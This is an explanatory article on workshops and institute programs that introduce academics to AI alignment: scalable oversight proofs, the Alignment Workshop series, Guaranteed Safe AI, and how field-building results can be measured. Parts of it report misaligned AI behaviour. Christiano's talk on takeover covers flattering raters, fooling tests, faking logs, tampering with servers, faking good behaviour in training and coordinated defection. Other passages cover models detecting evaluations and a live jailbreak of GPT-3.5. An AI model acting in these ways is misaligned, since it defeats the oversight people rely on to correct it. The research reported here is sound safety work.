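# Workshops and research-institute programs that introduce academics to AI alignment

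## What these meetings are for, and how their results can be judged

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Since the 2010s, organizers have held meetings to draw established researchers from machine learning, theoretical computer science, mathematics and other fields into working on alignment. Many of these are bridging workshops, where outside researchers spend a few days learning what alignment involves and talking with people who already work on it. Others are held at theory institutes, research centers that host visiting scholars for programs on a chosen subject and can keep both groups in one building for weeks or months. Organizers disagree about which format works, and the disagreement is hard to settle, mainly because finding out what attendees did two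 years later is much harder than counting them.

### A problem a theorist would recognize

Researchers differ slightly on what alignment includes. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) calls a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends. The paper distinguishes alignment from safety because an aligned system can still fail for lack of ability, and can do great harm if its developer wants it to. *Our priority research areas*, a guide for grant applicants from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is broader, covering both how to build systems that do not attempt dangerous actions and how to stop systems that do.

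Machine learning researchers have been getting computers to do what people want for decades. *Opening Remarks* (2023), the opening talk of a February 2023 workshop, addressed why that might stop working. In speech recognition, people transcribe the audio, the network learns to imitate them, and anyone can read the transcripts to check them. A program of 100,000 lines is harder to check. Testing also helps less than one would hope. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

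*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives an example that a mathematician can easily understand. A company trains a language model to draft long legal contracts. Training requires a verdict on each draft, but only an expert who reads a passage can judge whether it is right, and paying one to read a whole contract for each verdict costs too much. The problem is whether someone who consults the expert on only a few passages can still trust the verdict, when the model may be misleading them. This is a case of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let weaker judges check the work of stronger AI systems.

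A complexity theorist will see this as an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The verifier should accept true statements and, with high probability, reject false ones. Theorists have studied such proofs since the 1980s, and the theorem IP = PSPACE shows that even a weak verifier can check any computation that fits in a polynomial amount of memory.

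The theorem does not apply to the contract, because it assumes the whole computation has been written down mathematically, and nobody can do that for a lawyer's judgment. Theorists therefore model the judgment as an oracle, a black box they can query but not look inside. A proof system relativizes if it works whatever the oracle is, and IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient method of this kind can cover every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on every answer the oracle gives, the verifier has to check them all. An older proposal, debate, avoids this problem by setting two AI systems against each other, but it requires one of them to be truthful.

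Chen and colleagues drop that requirement and restrict the computations instead. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version of the argument. The prover lists all the oracle's answers and shows that the claimed output follows from them. If the output is false, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong. A verifier who checks k of them at random then misses every error with probability at most (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 5%, sixty checks bring this below 5%, regardless of the list's length. Most of the technical work goes into showing efficiently that the output does follow from the list. To do this, Guan and colleagues restore the AI model to a saved state between questions, so that its answer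 to one question cannot depend on the others. In their test, with a small image classifier as the oracle, the verifier made a median of about 76 queries, while direct computation needed up to 67 million.

How much of alignment this captures is debatable. A contract that one bad clause can ruin is not robust. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but that will not suit every task. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for work on quantum computing who spent two years on leave at OpenAI, raises a more basic difficulty in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025). He points out that theorems such as IP = PSPACE presuppose a formal statement to verify, and that nobody has one for "this AI will be nice". Finding it may be most of the problem. An oracle avoids this difficulty only where people can reliably judge the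 individual pieces.

### Why established academics

The obvious reason to recruit academics is their skill. Aaronson describes recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical, with researchers trying things and seeing what works. The fear is that methods with no theory behind them will fail on systems much stronger than the ones researchers tested them on. Demand also extends beyond theorists. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) lists grants in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives shape behavior and now want to apply their methods to AI systems.

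A professor who joins the field also brings students. Aaronson has a three-year grant to build a group at the University of Texas at Austin, and he opened his talk by advertising PhD places and two-year postdoctoral fellowships. Anwar and colleagues also had students in mind when they made each of their 200-odd open questions roughly the size of a dissertation.

These meetings are also meant to raise the field's standing. The speaker in *Opening Remarks* wanted to make AI safety mainstream in machine learning and offered an explanation of why it was not. In this account, early thinkers about alignment asked what would happen if machines could do science and engineering, while machine learning researchers had learned to distrust such talk during the "AI winter", the decades of slow progress and disappointed hopes. The two groups had little contact. This is an insider's history, and it conveniently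 treats the skeptics' doubts as a habit they had failed to outgrow, though some of them may simply have found the arguments weak. But it explains why organizers care so much about who attends. When respected researchers take a subject seriously, a student can choose it without looking eccentric.

The last reason is independence from AI companies. While at OpenAI, Aaronson devised a way to mark a language model's text so that a detector could recognize it. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers. Academics elsewhere have since made further progress on the problem without needing a product team's approval. At a meeting described in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Zhijing Jin of the Max Planck Institute argued that research on democratic values and on social and political harms needs the independence that academic settings allow. That independence is limited,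 because £5.6 million of the £27 million that UK AISI and its partners have raised for alignment research comes from OpenAI, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers.

### Five formats and one ladder

A short invitation-only workshop gathers dozens or hundreds of researchers for a day or two of talks and conversation. At a small writing workshop, a much smaller group must write a paper together. An institute program brings visitors to a theory institute for weeks or months. Its long-term participants, who stay for most of the program, work alongside one another, while other people come for a single workshop. A meeting built on one theory introduces academics to alignment through a piece of mathematics. The main example is singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behavior.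 A recurring open meeting takes place every year and admits people the organizers didn't think to invite.

A guest gives up two days for one of these and a semester for another, so a count of guests is a poor way to compare them. A ladder of results does better:

1. The person attended.
2. The person came back to a later meeting.
3. The person wrote on alignment afterwards, without a coauthor from the meeting.
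4. The person wrote on alignment with someone they met there.
5. The person founded or joined a group that works on alignment.

People can skip rungs, as when someone writes an alignment paper but never attends another workshop. The ladder ranks how far a meeting's visible consequences reach, so a higher rung doesn't always mean a more valuable result. One good theorem by a single author can matter more than a new organization that achieves little.

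A lasting collaboration is joint alignment work, a shared organization or a research group that is still active at least a year after the meeting it is traced to. A lasting entry is a participant's continued alignment work after a meeting, alone or with others. One-off attendance means taking part in a meeting with no traceable alignment work afterwards, so a person who comes to three workshops and never works on the subject counts as three one-off attendances. Because of the one-year requirement, five people who meet, write a position paper in three months and go back to their old subjects have reached the fourth rung without forming a lasting collaboration. One-off attendance may also have effects that no public record would show. For example, a professor may referee alignment papers more kindly after a workshop, or encourage a student whose interest they would otherwise have ignored.

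### What the evidence can show

Attendance figures are easy to find, but they show only how many people came. On its *Past Events* page, the research organization FAR.AI gives a figure of 80 leading machine learning researchers for its first Alignment Workshop in 2023. The London workshop of March 2026 drew more than 200 people, but that number includes policymakers and others who were never candidates for alignment research. Lists of names from successive years would show who came back, but they are hard to get for closed meetings. For example, *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* (2026) announces a one-day meeting for academics under the Chatham House Rule, which lets guests repeat what they heard but not reveal who was there. The organizers also hoped for longer-term research partnerships and a "durable pipeline" of talent, and it seems fair to judge a meeting by whether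 it achieves such goals.

Organizers also publish testimonials, but they choose which ones to include. FAR.AI quotes Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin, who calls the workshop "the most productive academic event per unit of time" that he has attended. It also quotes Anca Dragan, whom it identifies as director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and who already knew the subject well. Such praise is decent evidence that busy people found the meeting worth their time, but no evidence that anyone changed their research direction.

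Acknowledgments in papers are better evidence, because the author writes them and they tie a specific paper to a specific meeting. But authors may thank a meeting out of politeness or forget to mention one that helped. Proceedings, the published papers of a meeting, record who wrote with whom, though a reader has to check for earlier joint papers before concluding that two coauthors met there. Researchers also often submit work they finished before arriving.

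Job moves are public and do not depend on survey answers, but they can still mislead. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, points out that a placement enlarges the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the post. Job moves also reveal little about established academics, because tenured professors seldom change jobs, and one who moves a whole laboratory into alignment research keeps the same title. For them, publications and students' theses are better evidence.

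### The selection effect

Workshops on alignment attract people who are already interested in it, so an organizer can mistakenly credit a workshop with what its participants would have done anyway. This error is called the selection effect. Suppose 80 researchers are invited to a workshop, all of them attend, and 20 of them work on alignment two years later. If 15 of those 20 were already moving toward alignment when they were invited, which may well be how the organizer had heard of them, then the workshop brought at most five people into the field. That is about 6% of the participants, rather than a quarter.

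Even five may overstate the workshop's effect. Suppose the organizer also follows 65 similar researchers who wanted to attend but couldn't because of a scheduling conflict, none of whom were already moving toward alignment. If three of them take up alignment anyway, the workshop's contribution drops to about two people, and with numbers this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

The invented figures are plausible. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* traces the 342 people accepted onto the organization's introductory course in 2022. At the start, 18 of them worked on AI safety; by 2024, 123 did. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already written in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not otherwise be working in it. At roughly £440 a student, the course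 cost about £1,400 for each additional person if one counts all 105, and about £7,500, or five times as much, if one counts only the 20. These were applicants to a course, many presumably early in their careers, so the proportions may not hold for professors.

BlueDot at least published the breakdown. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programs, mostly fellowships and courses, and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, although all of them turn away many applicants whom they could follow up. Programs that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants, and people who enjoyed a program are badly placed to judge that.

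Comparison matters more when the whole field is growing. The first round of UK AISI's grant program drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, which suggests that many academics will turn toward alignment when funding is available. A workshop organizer who counts all former attendees now in the field will include some who moved because of funding rather than the workshop.

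The 15 in the invented example may still be valuable to the organizer. Ryan Kidd of MATS, one of the audited fellowships, replied to Thomas-Walters that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. That is a reasonable aim, and a workshop could share it. But a head count of former guests isn't enough to show that a workshop saved people time. That would take evidence such as how long comparable researchers who didn't attend took to produce a first alignment paper.

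## The case for short, invitation-only workshops: the Alignment Workshop series

In the shortest of the five formats, respected colleagues explain why alignment worries them and leave time for argument. The theory is that senior researchers seldom change their priorities because of something a stranger posted online, but find it harder to dismiss a colleague with a strong technical record. A private meeting also lets skeptics ask blunt questions or concede points without doing so in public.

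In *Opening Remarks*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, cited Arthur C. Clarke's book *Profiles of the Future*, which describes experts who declared atomic energy and spaceflight impossible shortly before both arrived. Clarke blamed a failure of imagination, and Sutskever hoped attendees would be less prone to it by the end of the second day. An appeal to imagination might persuade people who had never seriously pictured a machine that does science, but skeptics who had already weighed the arguments would need better ones, regardless of who presented them.

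### San Francisco, February 2023

Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organized the first Alignment Workshop, held in San Francisco on February 27 and 28, 2023. *Alignment Workshop talks* (Ngo, 2023) lists seven main talks.

The talks began with the prospect of very capable AI, moved on to what could go wrong, and ended with what a researcher might do about it. Sutskever argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, was extremely likely within his listeners' lifetimes. Steinhardt (2023), in *Aligning Massive Models*, then tried to connect visible failures in current systems with the failures alignment researchers feared in later ones.

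Cotra (2023) explained in *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky* why the obvious response, measuring the danger, could mislead. Suppose larger models need fewer and fewer training examples to pass a safety test. The same result could mean that they are naturally safer, or that they are quicker at working out what the testers want, in which case they could behave quite differently once nobody was able to retrain them.

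Paul Christiano then described how AI systems might take control from people. Jan Leike and Chris Olah presented two lines of research, and Hendrycks, in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, reviewed the dangers others had raised before turning to possible projects. The published list of talks is probably incomplete, because Cotra and Christiano both refer to a talk by a Rohin, presumably Rohin Shah of DeepMind, that is not on it.

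The program also included nineteen lightning talks, many by speakers known for their work outside alignment. Vincent Conitzer came from game theory, Lionel Levine from probability, and Boaz Barak and Scott Aaronson from theoretical computer science. Aaronson spoke about cryptographic backdoors in language models, and Levine about the social dynamics of reinforcement learning systems. To prepare a talk, guests had to work out how their own subject related to alignment, so the talks were an easy way to get them thinking about it.

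Some speakers also challenged the main program. Barak urged a focus on the medium term. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. If he is right, a very capable AI that relentlessly pursues one goal is less plausible. But not all the speakers were newcomers. Aaronson had already begun his leave at OpenAI, and Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman were already working on alignment.

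### A risk talk: how AI systems might take over

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) warned that his talk would be "a little bit on the crazier end" and completely non-technical. He asked his listeners to imagine a world in which AI systems run factories and data centers, write most code and make most trades. Few people would understand any of these domains in detail, so developers would increasingly judge systems by their results, and other AI systems would do most of the monitoring. Christiano thought that if all these systems acted together against humanity, they would probably succeed. He regarded this as the uncontroversial part, since it was also true of the futures he was optimistic about.

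Why they would do so is harder to establish. A system trained to produce outcomes that people rate highly can earn a good rating by doing the job or by corrupting the measurement. Christiano described increasingly serious ways of corrupting it: flattering the rater, writing code that fools the tests, faking logs, and tampering with a server so that nobody can reconstruct what happened. At the extreme, AI systems take control and no human can ever correct the rating.

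When developers catch a small offense and penalize it, the system may learn to behave honestly, or it may learn to avoid only the offenses that people will catch. Both policies avoid the penalty, and Christiano said it was unclear which one training would produce. He also described a system that ends up with an arbitrary goal and behaves well during training so that developers won't change it.

He still had to explain why many systems would fail at once, because a single bad one is manageable if the others stop or report it. He compared the systems to people deciding whether to join a coup. Joining makes sense only if enough others join, so they may all stay loyal for years, then defect together when a shock such as a war makes success look likely.

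The audience interrupted throughout. One person pointed out that if the power grid failed today, a large fraction of humanity would die. Christiano agreed that dependence on machines was unremarkable, and said the claim that needed defending was that AI systems might be motivated to take over. Another listener asked how much of the problem would remain if a system stayed uncertain about what people wanted and treated their feedback as evidence. Christiano replied that this depended on the system's starting beliefs and how it learned from the evidence, and that he couldn't give a satisfying answer on the spot. He ran out of time before showing all his slides.

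He had the most trouble with motive, so he put his conclusions at "tens of percent" rather than very likely. He also expected that, if the danger was real, researchers would probably see clear experimental signs of it first. This hedging suits the audience, because a machine learning researcher could reject half the story and still think the rest deserved some research.

### A research talk: reading a neural network

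Olah (2023) opened *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* by recalling that a longtime colleague had once told him, matter-of-factly, that all interpretability research was bullshit. He suspected that some people in the room agreed, and he invited them to argue with him during office hours.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. Olah compared a network's parameters to a compiled program for which nobody wrote source code. In an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, his team found a unit that responds to cars and traced it back to earlier units that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. The connections make sense once one knows what each unit detects, because the car unit responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

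Unfortunately, many units respond to several unrelated things. Olah explains this by superposition, in which features share neurons so that the network can represent more features than it has neurons. In small artificial networks, his group fit five features into a two-dimensional space, three more than would fit without interference. The features are like five arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. No two arrows are perpendicular, so features that are active together interfere with each other, but this seldom happens if features are rare. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then when one is active, the chance that any of the other four is active too is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%.

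For safety, Olah wanted to be able to say that a model would never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation. He thought researchers might establish this by showing that the model contains no feature that would take part in doing it. Superposition blocks this approach because researchers can't rule out a feature they have no way of finding. Olah worried more about this problem than about the size of modern networks, and he admitted that he could not yet define "feature" properly.

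He also told his guests why the problem might suit them. It needs little computing power, so an academic with no access to a large model could start on it the following week. It is connected to compressed sensing, an established area of mathematics. In small models, the features also arrange themselves into regular polyhedra, for reasons that were not yet understood.

### What the audience added

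The best evidence that guests did more than listen is the discussion prompted by *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023). Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed using AI to help people check AI, on the principle that judging a piece of work is generally easier than producing it. This led to an exchange about cryptography, where Leike acknowledged exceptions to the principle, and to a comparison with the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems in complexity theory.

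The experiment Leike most wanted people to remember tests whether AI assistance helps people evaluate a model's answers. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a real answer from a model, then show evaluators either the original or the altered version. If AI assistance works, evaluators who have it should find more of the planted flaws than those who don't. A listener objected that evaluators might be detecting that someone had altered the text, whether or not the alteration was a mistake. Leike called this a really good point and an open question. Authors hope to get this kind of criticism from a referee, and the listener raised it within a minute or so of hearing the idea.

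The talks left less time for argument than the case for closed workshops suggests. Leike twice put off a discussion until after his talk, and Olah asked people to hold their questions so that he could finish. The talks did not stay entirely private either. In September 2023, Ngo announced recordings and transcripts that included the interruptions, although the microphones missed many of the questions. Anyone can now study the arguments, so an invitation mainly adds the chance to discuss them with other attendees.

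### From 80 guests to 300

FAR.AI hosted the second workshop in New Orleans. Tan (2024) reports in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* that Ngo set two goals for it, bridging different approaches to AI risk and concentrating on concrete research. Been Kim, Roger Grosse, Zico Kolter and Bowman, who had given lightning talks in San Francisco, returned to give full talks. During his, Kolter demonstrated live how to bypass GPT-3.5's safeguards and got it to explain how to hotwire a car.

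At the next meeting, alignment researchers benefited from outside experience. As Tan recounts in *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), Nicholas Carlini described a decade of work on adversarial attacks, inputs designed to make a model fail, in which thousands of papers had produced little progress. He blamed poorly chosen problems and weak evaluations, and asked alignment researchers to learn from these mistakes. Nearly 100 people stayed the next day for an informal "unconference", which had another 18 lightning talks and five discussion sessions.

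Policy took up more of the program in Santa Cruz that autumn. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) lists talks on regulation in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China, and an evening postmortem on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. The Singapore workshop the following spring had more than 40 presentations in one day, 20 of them five minutes long (*Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025). The largest meeting, in San Diego, had a panel of leading funders and another of safety staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025). *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a program that ranged from the geometry of a model's internals to national regulation.

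| Meeting | Date | Attendance | Next to a conference? | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | February 27–28, 2023 | 80 | No | Ngo |
| New Orleans | December 10–11, 2023 | 149 | NeurIPS | Tan |
| Vienna | July 21, 2024 | 129 | ICML | Tan |
| Santa Cruz | October 24–25, 2024 | 160 | No | *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* |
| Singapore | April 23, 2025 | Over 150 | ICLR | *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* |
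| San Diego | December 1–2, 2025 | Over 300 | NeurIPS | *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* |
| London | March 2–3, 2026 | Over 200 | No | *London Alignment Workshop 2026* |
| Seoul | July 6, 2026 | Nearly 200 | ICML | *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* |

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the main machine learning conferences. When organizers hold a workshop beside one of them, many of the people they want are already in town. This makes attending even easier, so attendance may also be a weaker sign of interest.

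The arguments changed along with the size of the workshops. In 2023, Cotra used made-up graphs to illustrate the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. In San Diego in 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research presented measurements. Signs that a model knew it was being evaluated had risen from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These measurements made the concern easier for newcomers to follow and gave them a method to question.

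### Is the series still for outsiders?

FAR.AI doesn't publish guest lists, so the speakers have to serve as a rough guide to who attends, and many of them are regulars. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, appeared on the program of all six meetings from Vienna to Seoul, and Daniel Kang spoke at three in a row. A panel of alignment funders mainly interests people who already want money for alignment. Even in New Orleans, Tan described the central focus as uniting the global alignment community, which is different from introducing newcomers to it.

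New people still appear at the workshops. Santosh Vempala, a theoretical computer scientist at Georgia Tech, explained in San Diego why language models hallucinate, and Kamalika Chaudhuri spoke about the privacy problems of AI agents. In London, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and UK AISI used the ape-language experiments of the 1970s to argue that current research on scheming AI may be circular. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, that workshop's five-member program committee included the head of FAR.AI and researchers with posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, who works on democratic input into AI.

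The shift may partly reflect success. Many more machine learning researchers work on safety now than in early 2023, so someone who counted as an outsider then may count as an insider today without having changed much. Still, the series looks mainly like a selective conference for an existing field that also includes some outsiders. FAR.AI's decision to co-host a separate Cambridge meeting for academics suggests that introducing professors to the subject again needs its own event.

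### What is known about results

FAR.AI publishes recordings, summaries of talks, attendance figures and testimonials. Its accounts of the eight meetings include no participant survey and no count of guests who later took up alignment research or worked with someone they had met. Tan mentions positive feedback in New Orleans without giving numbers, and credits that workshop with helping to bring alignment into the mainstream without explaining how one could tell. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) gives another attendance figure, reporting that the organization's field-building events had reached more than 160 machine learning experts.

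All three testimonials on *Past Events* come from people close to the series. Brad Knox was on the program committee for the Vienna workshop. Anca Dragan was on the Santa Cruz committee and gave the opening talk there. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has given three keynotes.

Bengio, one of the most prominent converts in the field, is an awkward case for the theory behind these workshops. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* reports that he had been skeptical about AI risk but changed his mind after the release of ChatGPT and the jumps in capability that followed, when he began to worry about the future of his children and grandchild. ChatGPT and concern for his family seem to have persuaded him. Colleagues may have helped, but the account does not mention a closed meeting.

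*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) shows more usefully what a guest can gain from two days. The writer, who had moved into AI safety from physics and industry, was on a fellowship in Cambridge. Only about 15% of the fellows who applied for the London workshop were invited. The writer used an app that listed everyone present to arrange three or four individual meetings a day, and asked many people why researchers usually study a model's activations, which change with every input, rather than its weights. Two of them independently recommended the same expert, who went through the project as if refereeing a paper. Another researcher suggested over coffee that they might collaborate after the fellowship.

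This is good evidence that the format can speed up a project, but little evidence about recruitment, because the writer had joined the field before applying. It also doesn't show that the workshop led to a collaboration, let alone one that lasted a year, because the collaboration was still only a possibility.

Other evidence of the workshops' influence is just as weak. Jesse Hoogland launched an alignment organization called Resolution in Seoul, but the idea for it may have come from elsewhere. The clearest product *Past Events* mentions, a position paper on "Guaranteed Safe AI", came out of a separate specialized workshop.

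Better follow-up, such as an annual email asking former guests three questions about what they work on and with whom, would cost little compared with what funders have spent. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop, or about $1,100 per participant if that covered the whole cost. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024) records another $1.8 million over two years for FAR.AI's wider program of events and outreach. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* lists a further $6.65 million for the same program.

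### Can two days start any research?

A critic can fairly object that a short workshop can't get a professor started on alignment research. A professor needs months to learn a new subject, find a tractable problem and get a student working on it, and a series of five-minute talks accomplishes none of this. Even someone whom Christiano persuaded would have gone home worried but without a research project.

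Many of Sutskever's guests had never encountered the basic ideas, and in *Opening Remarks* he said that understanding what the problems are and why they are hard "would already be a useful result". On this view, the workshop only introduces the problems, and the research happens elsewhere. FAR.AI's later practice is consistent with this, since it runs specialized workshops for focused research and keeps the Alignment Workshops for broader discussion.

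The reply is reasonable, and Olah's talk strengthens it, since he gave his listeners a definite problem they could work on at home. But if the workshop is an introduction, its value depends on what guests did in the months after they left. The organizers know who the 80 people in San Francisco were and, nearly four years later, could still ask them what they did.

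## The case for small meetings that must write a paper

If a meeting must produce a paper, its organizers can see whether it led to any work without surveying the guests later. Writing should also improve the discussion. Researchers from different fields can talk for two days while meaning different things by "safe" or "model", and may notice only when they have to agree on a written definition. People who didn't attend can then build on the paper or criticize it.

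The main example is a workshop that FAR.AI held in Berkeley on April 19, 2024. Its page, *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, describes the guests as leading scientists who had "independently converged" on the goal of giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The next month, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) set out what the approaches to this goal had in common. Its seventeen authors include Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. Others, such as Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett, work on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software or hardware meets its specification.

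A month is very little time for seventeen people to agree on a long paper, but the work had begun earlier. Ben Goldhaber, who coordinated the project with Nora Ammann, explained its origins in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Several of the senior authors met at the AI safety summit, a large government event at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and noticed how much their plans overlapped. A series of workshops followed. In the acknowledgments, four authors call the summit "a key causal factor in this paper's creation". The small meetings still made a real contribution by helping to get the text written, since many people who discover at a conference that they agree never do anything about it.

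### How a guarantee would work

Testers can find failures, but they can't show that there are no others. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of evaluation. They would like AI to follow the example of bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but engineers with better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

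Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that the system violates it.

Suppose an AI system controls the heater in a chemical tank and can switch it on or off once a minute. The specification requires the tank to stay below 80°C. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 2°C a minute with the heater on and doesn't rise with it off. The verifier blocks any heating command when the tank is at 78°C or above. A minute of heating from below 78°C can't bring the tank to 80°C, and at higher temperatures the heater stays off, so the temperature can't rise. A tank that starts below 80°C therefore stays below it whatever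 the AI system tries to do, and nobody has to understand how the system chooses its actions.

The proof is only as reliable as the two rules. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in them. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in 10,000, the tank stays safe for an hour (60 steps) with probability at least 99.4%. Over a week (10,080 steps), the bound drops to about 36%. But someone has to estimate ε from data or experience, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the proof was supposed to remove.

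The authors disagree about how to build each part, so they rank the options on scales. The scale for world models runs from level 0, which has no world model, through black-box simulators and models that experts have audited, to models derived from the laws of physics. The scale for verifiers has eleven levels, and the highest is a proof short enough for a person to check. These scales may be the most useful result of writing together, because two researchers with rival plans can use them to say exactly where they differ.

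They also let everyone sign without choosing a plan. The definition of a guaranteed safe system even allows asymptotic guarantees, which become reliable only as computing time grows without limit, although the authors later write that strong guarantees require more. Fewer people would probably have signed a stricter paper.

### Is the world too hard to model?

A heated tank is about as simple as physical systems get. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can represent most of the world as one. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but they never proved that the spacecraft would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of a Mars mission's risk of failure.

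Biology is much harder. As one application, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a system that checks whether someone could use a given DNA sequence to do harm. Dickson replies that predicting the effects of a new virus would mean simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed measurements of a body to start from. Misinformation raises another problem, because a chatbot's answer can spread anywhere, and it's unclear whose mind the model should include.

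Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who is thanked in the paper for his feedback, is just as doubtful. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he likened the advances in microbiology that such proposals would require to a thousand years of progress. He broadly favored using AI to write verified software but didn't think it could replace work on AI safety.

Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, concedes that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect. But a model can be inexact and still be true. If the tank warms by 1.3°C in one minute and 1.9°C in the next, "at most 2°C" is correct both times. Such a model, which specialists call a sound overapproximation, also reduces the need for exact starting measurements. Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a more cautious backup system when the two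 diverge. She also argues that critics demand too much certainty, because a proof that the risk is at most 1% is still a guarantee.

This is a good answer for the tank, and probably for many other machines. For the virus, it describes the kind of model researchers need but doesn't show that anyone can build it. A rule loose enough that we could be certain it holds for the human body might forbid almost every DNA sequence, including harmless ones. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest something narrower, a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That might require only a list of forbidden sequences, but a list wouldn't stop a virus nobody had thought of.

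The paper also replies, more boldly, that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity. This inference is too hasty, because an AI system has to model only one way of doing harm, while a verifier has to rule out all of them. The accurate model might also be inside a neural network where nobody can inspect it.

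### What the authors did next

Some of the seventeen had worked together before. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had published a plan for provably safe systems in 2023, and Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, both at Oxford, had written several papers together. Goldhaber described the convergence more cautiously than FAR.AI did, saying it happened "almost independently or to some extent independently". Eight of the authors had already written, alone or with others, one of the research agendas the paper was meant to unite. So the project didn't bring those eight into the field, though it may have led them to work together.

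The monthly Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars took their name from the paper, but they probably did not start because of it. The seminars began in April 2024 (Lummis, *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review*, 2024). They met on second Thursdays (Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, *Provable AI Safety seminars, April 2024*, 2024), so the first was probably eight days before the workshop. In Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024), the organizers explain that they dropped their old name because the paper's term described their subject better.

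The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars held eight sessions in 2024, including talks by Bengio and Omohundro, and gained about 230 subscribers. In late 2025, 58 people attended a talk by Barrett (Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, *When AI met AR*). The series is cheap to run, but its funding is not secure. In a funding appeal, Manifund's *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026*, the organizers asked for $10,000 to commit to monthly sessions and expected to hold them only sporadically without new money.

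At least nine of the position paper's seventeen authors met again at the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit in San Francisco on March 8 and 9, 2025. They included seven of the nine speakers and two of the three organizers, Ammann and Goldhaber. The summit's page mentions no new joint paper or grant. Omohundro and Goldhaber had published an essay together on provably safe AI in August 2024, three months after the position paper, but that is a modest result for a group of this size.

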